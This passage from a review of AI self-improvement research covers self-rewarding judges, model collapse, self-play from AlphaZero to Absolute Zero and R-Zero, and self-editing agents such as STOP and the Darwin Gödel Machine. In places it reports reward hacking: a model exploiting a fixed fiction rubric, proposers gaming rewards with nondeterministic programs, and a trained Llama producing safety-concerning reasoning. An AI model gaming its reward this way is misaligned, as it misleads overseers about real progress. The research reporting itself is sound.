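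The collapse in longer runs is compatible with this account, since a habit of answering "1" is an error that every question shares. Wilson and colleagues did not study that stage, because their runs covered about 5,000 questions and the peak that Shafayat and colleagues observed on DAPO came after 6,400 to 9,600. The two papers also disagree about votes from a frozen model, which Wilson and colleagues found supplied far less of the correct update but Shafayat and colleagues used to reach similar accuracy.

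### Confidence as the reward

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards remove this requirement by using the model's token probabilities instead. INTUITOR, a method from 2025, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far those probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Other methods reward low entropy. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 at even odds and 0.33 at nine to one, so the reward increases as the model favors either token more strongly, even if that token is wrong.

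This preference applies to every question, so a larger batch does not average it out. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison on a small Qwen3 model, INTUITOR's update had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the correct update, or 0.97 after they removed the effect of response length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the similarity was 0.76 to 0.79 after the same correction. Confidence rewards may therefore suit some models much better than others.

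### Models that grade their own writing

A model can give written judgements of replies to open-ended requests, such as those for essays or advice. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, starts with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a small set of human examples. The model writes several replies to each prompt and scores them according to written instructions. Training then makes the highest-scoring reply more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model writes and judges the replies for the next round, so its judging can improve along with its writing. Both improved over three rounds, but the replies also became much longer, and model judges often favour longer replies.

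Rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) make model judges harder to fool. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 preferred the right reply in 54 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 36 per cent. With one, both reached 75 per cent.

A model in training can also learn to exploit a rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction under a fixed rubric. Its reward climbed steadily, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's. Their proposed method instead changes the rubric during training. A frozen copy of the original model compares replies in pairs, and each reply's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the program adds a criterion that gets half the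 total weight, and the older criteria share the other half. With three criteria, the weights are one half, one quarter and one quarter.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.2 as an outside judge, its stories won 73.9 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark, against 57.5 per cent for a model trained with a fixed rubric. On another benchmark, the two trained models scored 80.9 and 80.3 points, compared with 77.0 for the original. Motwani and colleagues also report gains on health questions. The human preferences are the strongest evidence here because they don't rely on the training judge or any other model.

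### Model collapse

Researchers also use "model collapse" for degradation that occurs without any reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on unfiltered output from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations drifted towards repetitive text that bore little resemblance to the original. In one example from a small language model, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation.

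Sampling alone can cause this. A phrase that makes up one in 1,000 of a model's phrases has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from, and the loss carries over to every later generation. The spread of a set of numbers can shrink in a similar way. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous one, using the standard maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each time, to 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations.

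Keeping real data in the mix slows or prevents the loss. Shumailov and colleagues found much less degradation when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed what happens when new data joins the old data instead of replacing it. In their simplified model, replacement multiplies the original error by n after n generations. Accumulation multiplies it by

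1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the factors are 10 and 1.55. Small language models showed the same contrast. The training set grows with every generation, however, so this protection costs more computing power each time if the models train on all of it.

The other main reply is to filter the generated data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng and colleagues studied models that calculate properties of matrices and models that summarise news. Both got worse when trained on generated data, but selecting the data with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent this.

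Loops such as STaR have both protections, since they keep the original questions, discard wrong answers and restart from the base model in each round. But checking correctness does not preserve variety. If a model solves a problem by one valid method 90 per cent of the time and by another 10 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten kept solutions will omit the rarer method. The check cannot restore it, whereas a stock of human or earlier solutions might. The findings on model collapse concern models that imitate generated text, and Shafayat and colleagues leave open how far those findings apply to reinforcement learning.

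## Self-play in games and in generated problems

A model that grades its own answers may learn to be consistent or confident rather than correct. Games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, so people have to supply the rules but no examples of good play.

### An opponent of equal strength

An opponent can be too strong or too weak to learn from. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, a player facing an opponent rated d points higher has an expected score of

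1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A beginner who is 800 points behind scores about 1 per cent, so good and bad moves lead to almost the same result. Against a copy of itself, a program scores 50 per cent, close to the pass rate that developers aim for when they choose tasks. Self-play maintains this level without anyone measuring difficulty, because each improvement in the player also improves the opponent.

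Arthur Samuel of IBM used self-play in a checkers program described in 1959. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces. Two copies of the program played each other, one adjusting its weights during play and the other keeping them fixed. When the learning copy won, the fixed copy adopted its weights. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a neural network and temporal-difference learning in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. After about 1.5 million games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best human players, although its strongest versions also used features that Tesauro had designed.

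### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned only from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero.

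AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through many short simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. N is the number of earlier simulations that continued from this position, n is the number of those that chose this move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

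Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0, while B has 20 visits and an average value of 0.4. With c = 1.5, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.61, so the next simulation follows B. If the averages don't change, so do the next 700, leaving A with 10 per cent of the visits and B with 90 per cent. The search has reversed the network's ranking by evaluating the positions each move leads to. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it, when the program played the move the network rated most probable.

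The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + k · ‖θ‖²

where p is the network's probability for each move, π is the share of search visits that the move received, and θ stands for the weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting results, the second makes it imitate the search, and the third discourages large weights. If v was 0.4 and the player won, the first term is 0.36. In the example with moves A and B, the second term is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.33 if the network matched the search exactly.

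The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better moves to imitate. This is expert iteration, with the tree search as the expert. As an additional safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new version to generate training games only after it had won 55 per cent of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero omitted this test and always generated games with its latest weights.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game and played 100-game matches against leading programs.

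| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

With 5,000 specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. When playing chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move and small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, under conditions closer to those of a tournament, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

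*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games, since the best chess and shogi programs had relied on game-specific methods. But all three have exact rules, which let the program simulate any move with almost no computation and determine the result with certainty.

### Cycles and AlphaStar's league

In rock-paper-scissors, a player that only learns to beat its latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It wins after every change without getting better overall. Self-play can cycle like this in any game without a single best strategy. One remedy is to practise against older versions of the player too. If a third of the opponents play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, no choice has an advantage.

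DeepMind used a larger version of this remedy for AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its league contained main agents, saved copies of earlier agents, and "exploiters" trained to expose weaknesses. Some exploiters trained against the current main agents, and others against the whole league. The main agents played difficult opponents more often. Under one such rule, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the agent's probability of winning. An agent that beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time would play 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games against them, respectively.

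AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. But it started by imitating human games, so its success was not due to self-play alone.

Even in Go, self-play can leave weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't expose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a strong program that had learned from self-play. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games, largely by steering KataGo into a kind of position it misjudged.

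### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Mathematics and programming have no opponent or winner, but having a proposer write problems and a solver answer them can create a similar contest. In a game, the rules also ensure that positions are legal and results are correct. A proposer–solver system needs another way to ensure that problems are valid and answers are judged correctly.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both proposes and solves tasks, each consisting of a Python program, an input and an output. The solver gets part of the task and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits given examples. In the simplest case, the proposer writes a program and an input, and a code executor runs them to obtain the correct output, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer. The executor also rejects invalid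 programs and checks the solver's answers.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5, but a very hard problem is likely to go unsolved and earn nothing. If the true pass rate is q, the expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is about 0.26.

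R-Zero (2025) has no executor. It trains two copies of the same base model, one as the proposer and one as the solver, and rewards the solver by majority vote. The proposer earns

1 − 2 · |p − ½| − a penalty for repetitive questions

where p is now the share of answers that match the majority. The reward is highest when half of them match. An ambiguous question can produce the same split as a hard one, and when only half the answers agree, the majority may well be wrong.

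Absolute Zero improved mathematics accuracy even though it trained only on code tasks. Zhao and colleagues report average gains in mathematics of 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and 15.2 points for a code model of the same size. The code model started 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Average gains across mathematics and coding grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a code model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues also found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote reasoning that raised safety concerns.

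*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE, with documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
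| R-Few, with about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero produces modest gains, and nearly a third of the smaller model's improvement comes from one benchmark of school word problems. The comparison is also uneven, because Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the results for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper.

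R-Zero's progress soon levels off. Chengsong Huang and colleagues, who developed it, found that the accuracy of its majority-vote labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds as the questions got harder. A proposer can also settle on a narrow range of familiar questions. Yu and colleagues' R-Few delays the plateau by showing the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and including such examples in the solver's training.

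*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of R-Zero and a related method declined after two rounds, while its own method improved for at least ten. The method scores answers with a learned judge, which is also trained during self-play. To avoid using the judge's own scores as labels, the method assumes that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, and that an answer assembled from solved subproblems is better than one written in a single attempt. Both assumptions can fail on individual questions, but they give the judge new information to learn from.

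### Problems from documents and theorems

A proposer and solver with the same knowledge also share the same mistakes. *SPICE* (2025) addresses this by having the proposer write questions from documents in a large text collection. The correct answer comes from the document, which the solver doesn't see. SPICE's proposer reward is highest when half the solver's answers are correct, but it falls more gently than R-Zero's on either side. When a quarter of the answers are correct, the reward is 0.82, compared with 0.5 under R-Zero's formula before any penalty.

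*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from questions to whole environments, such as games or tool-use tasks that take several steps. A model writes each environment as a program, together with a hint, and plays it with and without the hint. Its reward for designing the environment is the difference between the two scores. This difference estimates regret, as in PAIRED, so the model earns nothing for environments that are impossible or that it has already mastered. With a 30-billion-weight model, SPADE beat the best method with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks. However, the model also writes the code that scores the player, so an error in that code can reward the wrong behaviour.

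Formal mathematics has a stronger check, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify each proof. In STP, a method Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, a language model proposes statements related to known theorems and tries to prove them in Lean. It learns to propose new statements from those it can prove only occasionally. STP proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with 13.2 per cent for the best earlier result from expert iteration.

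A proof checker shows that a statement is true but not that it is worth proving, so a proposer can earn rewards with complicated statements that do little to improve the prover. Later work by Bailey and colleagues adds a third model, a guide, that scores each statement for relevance.

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. It trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from roughly a million human-written problems. For an especially hard problem, it generates many variations and trains on those before returning to the original. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have.

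Other fields have their own checkers. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into equations that standard optimisation software can solve. The proposer's reward is the product of three scores, for validity, correct code and useful structure. The validity score is 0 or 1, so the proposer gets no reward for an invalid problem.

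### When self-play collapses

Researchers have mostly tried to stabilise self-play by improving its rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the choice of problems admitted to the training set matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a task from Absolute Zero, in which the proposer writes a Python program and the solver predicts its output. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. Without the filter, every proposer response in a readable format entered the training set.

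They also varied the rewards. The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. To rule out effects specific to Python, they repeated the experiments in a small artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the share of correct answers in tests.

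| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Claimed output | True output | Not tested | 0.006 | Not tested | 0.58 |

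Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language. In Python, every run with the filter improved greatly, and every run without it fell almost to zero. Tests on predicting inputs and writing code showed the same pattern.

The runs without the filter failed for two reasons. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, the model converged on a self-consistent wrong answer, much as it does when vote training collapses. If 10 of 16 answers are "7" and 6 are "8", each "7" earns 0.625 and each "8" earns 0.375, so training favours "7" even if it is wrong. Once all 16 answers match, they earn the same reward and GRPO provides no training signal, so the model is stuck with maximum reward and almost no correct answers. This happened within about 200 steps.

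When the reward depended on the true output and there was no filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. The recorded output was then only one of several possible results, and careful reasoning could not reliably match it. Such programs can't be written in the artificial language, so the language itself excluded some of the programs the filter would have removed, and runs without the filter stayed close to the starting accuracy.

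When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer used the true output than if it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer using the true output writes cleaner programs, so the solver's answers converge more easily, but the solver is not rewarded for converging on the correct answer.

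This explanation is less certain than the finding about the filter. Pu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which suggests the opposite. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer used the true output also had higher final accuracy than its counterpart (0.38 versus 0.18).

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter had to be by letting through a fixed share of the programs that failed it. They used the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims.

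| Share of failing programs admitted | Accuracy in predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The first warning sign, well before the collapse, was a widening gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems. At 5 per cent, this gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40 per cent, the average score across several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, although the model could no longer predict outputs.

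In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 per cent of failing programs. Accuracy after 500 steps was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict. Oddly, loosening the filter partway lowered accuracy more than admitting 5 per cent from the start, perhaps partly because of chance differences between runs.

The strict filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving at about step 440. It learned quickly for 160 steps and then improved more slowly on stored problems. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems qualified for the training set.

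The contrast in Python is far too large to be chance, but the claim that no reward can replace the filter rests on only four combinations. The paper defines the proposer's reward as 1 minus the solver's accuracy. Unlike Absolute Zero's formula, this reward was highest for problems that the solver never got right, which could encourage unpredictable programs. The gains in the artificial language are also uncertain, because they are only 7 to 10 points on a test of 150 problems, with a margin of error of about 8.

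### Self-play from random weights

The language models in these experiments had all learned from human text before self-play began. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the other, the learner, predicts their output one byte at a time. The language can express any computation, and every program in it runs without error.

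Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are always hard to predict and contain nothing to learn. Its reward is instead

| slope · (step sizes × change in weights) |

The slope is the learner's gradient on the program's output, and the change in weights is taken over the latest half of training. The step sizes come from the learner's training algorithm, and the dot means that the products are summed over all the weights. The reward is large when an output would move the learner in the same direction as its recent progress. It is small for output the learner has mastered, which gives almost no gradient, and for random bytes, which push the weights in unrelated directions. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several others on a small scale.

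They then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. Its loss followed the curve

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used and E is a floor that more computing does not lower. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about a quarter. Cowsik and colleagues note that these exponents are broadly similar to published ones for models trained directly on such data, which for text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

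Progress was much slower with programs drawn at random from the same language than with the adaptive generator. Within 512 rounds, the generator had produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these turned up among 164 million randomly drawn programs. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. But it did worse on text and code than a model trained on artificial grammars that researchers had designed to resemble the structure of language.

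These results show that a model can learn some patterns useful for predicting natural data without training on that data, but not that self-play can replace pretraining. A similar exponent means a similar rate of improvement, not a similar loss, and the floor E can be much higher for a model that has never seen natural data. Such training could not teach the model the capital of France, because that fact can't be derived from computation alone. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

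Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the loss on natural data (web text and DNA), but they never trained the model on either.

Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model with 24.4 million parameters that started from the self-play weights needed 35 per cent less audio data and 28 per cent less image data to finish training than one that started from random weights. Most of its advantage in loss had disappeared by then, and the comparison doesn't count the computing power used for self-play.

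### What "zero data" means

Absolute Zero and R-Zero use no human-written problems or answers during self-play, but they start from models trained on large amounts of human text and code. That text influences which problems the proposer writes and how the solver approaches them. It may also explain why Absolute Zero helped the code model more than the general one. J-Zero has another source of human knowledge in its judge, which starts as a reward model that other researchers had trained.

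In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without examples. The collections were clearly different, which they attribute to differences in pretraining. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question. The two most varied collections, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1, while a reference set of 175 existing tasks scored 20.0. Using that whole set to prompt new questions raised the score to 29.1.

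For these language models, "zero data" therefore means that nobody supplied more training problems after pretraining. The term fits AlphaZero better because its weights started out random, but it still relied on the rules of each game. Cowsik and colleagues come closest to using no data, and their learner knows no facts about the world.

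## Programs that rewrite their own code

In self-play, a model's weights change, but the training program that changes them stays the same. A program that can edit its own source code could also improve the part that makes the edits. It then needs a way to decide which edits to keep, because an edit that looks sensible can lower its performance or leave it unable to edit code. The best-known theoretical design accepts an edit only after proving that it is useful. Recent systems instead score the edited program on a set of tasks.

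### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself. The machine starts with four parts:

- a problem solver that acts in the environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm
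- a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life
- axioms that describe the hardware, the costs of computation, what is known about the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial code
- a proof searcher that generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them

The axioms can describe the machine's own code without circularity, much as a program can print its own source. The proof searcher looks for a proof of the following statement, called the target theorem:

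utility of switching to the rewrite at time t > utility of continuing with the current code

If the machine finds a proof before time t, it runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that making it is better than waiting for a better one. Suppose the expected total reward is 100 if the machine never changes its code and 105 after a certain rewrite. If the machine kept searching, it would find another rewrite worth 110, even after accounting for the resources used in the search. Continuing with the current code is then worth 110, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite. The guarantee depends on the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher, and it doesn't ensure that the machine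 will ever find a rewrite.

The search can also be extremely slow. The initial proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time according to its prior probability. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search can take on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as that program would take alone. Schmidhuber still calls the search optimal in its order of complexity, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof.

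The machine also has to ignore some changes that would help, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber considers this a minor concern because, he argues, people can't do much either when nobody can prove a rewrite useful. But people adopt many changes without proof after seeing them work in a trial.

The more practical obstacle is that nobody has axioms that predict how a trained model will behave. Schmidhuber's examples of changes that are easy to prove useful include doubling the speed of a subroutine, because the benefit is predictable. The benefit of most changes to a language-model agent is harder to predict. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect of giving a coding agent a new tool depends on the model's training and the task, even when the tool seems certain to help, and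 that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

### STOP, an improver that edits itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced proof with testing in a very small system. Their program, the improver, takes in a piece of code, a utility function that scores such code, and a language model. The first version asks the model for several improved versions of the code and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and U is a function that scores improvers, then

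Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(U, Iₜ₋₁, L)

U is the average score of an improver's solutions to a set of ordinary tasks. Only the improver's source code changes; the language model, tasks, scoring functions and number of rounds stay fixed.

The main task is to label strings of ten bits. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels given as examples are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first three rounds. The average fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed edits, such as replacing random strings, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver.

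GPT-4 often rewrote the improver to use established search methods. One version kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something more unusual. Zelikman and colleagues tested a successful improver from the fourth round on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. It scored 75.1 per cent on a logic problem called 3-SAT, compared with 21.2 per cent for the original, but only 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6 per cent.

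### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies testing to a complete coding agent and keeps many versions of it instead of one. Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them as a whole. They ran 80 rounds, and each round produced one new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
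2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a failed task, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a coding task and carries it out on its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from a benchmark.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

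1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children, and two childless agents that solve 40 and 20 per cent. Their chances are 24, 65 and 11 per cent, respectively. Even a weak agent can therefore become a parent, which turned out to be useful. The ancestors of the final agent include two that scored below their own parents.

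The agent can edit its main program, prompts, tools and helper functions. It can't change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the model that proposes improvements.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent. This roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the agents used OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model to solve tasks, and the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50. The improvements in these runs included tools for viewing part of a file or replacing a single passage, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

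Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The table shows the best agent's score in per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Archive, but always the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the initial agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Self-editing, but only the latest working agent kept | 23.0 | 14.0 |

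Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because a bad edit then affects everything that follows. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Each of the last two versions in the table cost about $10,000.

### Whether the gains carried over

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark they had not been developed on, to see whether the improvements were specific to one model or benchmark.

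| Agent developed on | Tested on | Model | Initial agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

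The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over well. On Polyglot, that agent did almost as well as the one developed there, which scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The Polyglot agent's improvements carried over much less, and its gains of little more than 1 point with the two Claude models could be noise. With the initial agent, both Claude models did far better than o3-mini, so the Polyglot run may mostly have fixed difficulties that o3-mini had with the original tools. In another test, an agent developed only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one developed on all the languages.

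The simplicity of the initial agent also explains part of the gain. With the agent's original tools, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on SWE-bench than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the tools were limiting the models' performance. A starting agent with better tools would have left less room for improvement.

SWE-bench has turned out to be flawed. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had filtered to keep only solvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from it that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in leading models' training data. The research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. These flaws are unlikely to explain a 30-point gain, because the initial and final agents used the same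 model and were scored on the same kind of tests. But they make the final agent's 50 per cent score an unreliable measure of how much real software work it could do.

### SICA and later systems

The self-improving coding agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison presented in 2025, also solves coding tasks and edits its own codebase. According to Gong and colleagues, it revises its orchestration code, which coordinates the model and its tools. Each new version of SICA is built from the best one so far. The reduced version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always picks the best agent as parent uses the same rule, and it scored 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench. That result is evidence about the rule but not about SICA itself, whose agent and tools are different.

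Several later systems change how the search chooses or combines agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its descendants. It favours an agent that scores 35 per cent but has descendants that reach 50 over one that scores 40 per cent but has descendants that score about 30. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. Zhou and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine as comparing how agents from two different lines handled the same task and using the differences to guide an edit.

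Others let the agent edit more of the system. Gödel Agent (2024) replaces parts of its own program while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent, described in the same survey, revises its scaffold, mainly the tools, during a software task. RRSI can change code, prompts, memory and stored skills together. It penalizes changes to the code, much as ordinary training uses penalties to prevent overfitting.

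Hyperagents (2026) goes furthest towards editing the procedure that produces the edits. It has a task agent and a meta-agent that proposes improvements, and both can be modified. Separating the two matters outside programming, because the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at editing its own code, whereas an agent that improves at writing fiction would not become a better programmer. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with gains in several fields.

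According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops evaluators alongside the agents, but in limited periods, so that the standard does not shift too quickly for scores to be useful. It therefore lacks the fixed benchmark that all the other testing systems here use to tell whether an edit helped.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
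|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | The hardware and its reserved storage, such as the clock |
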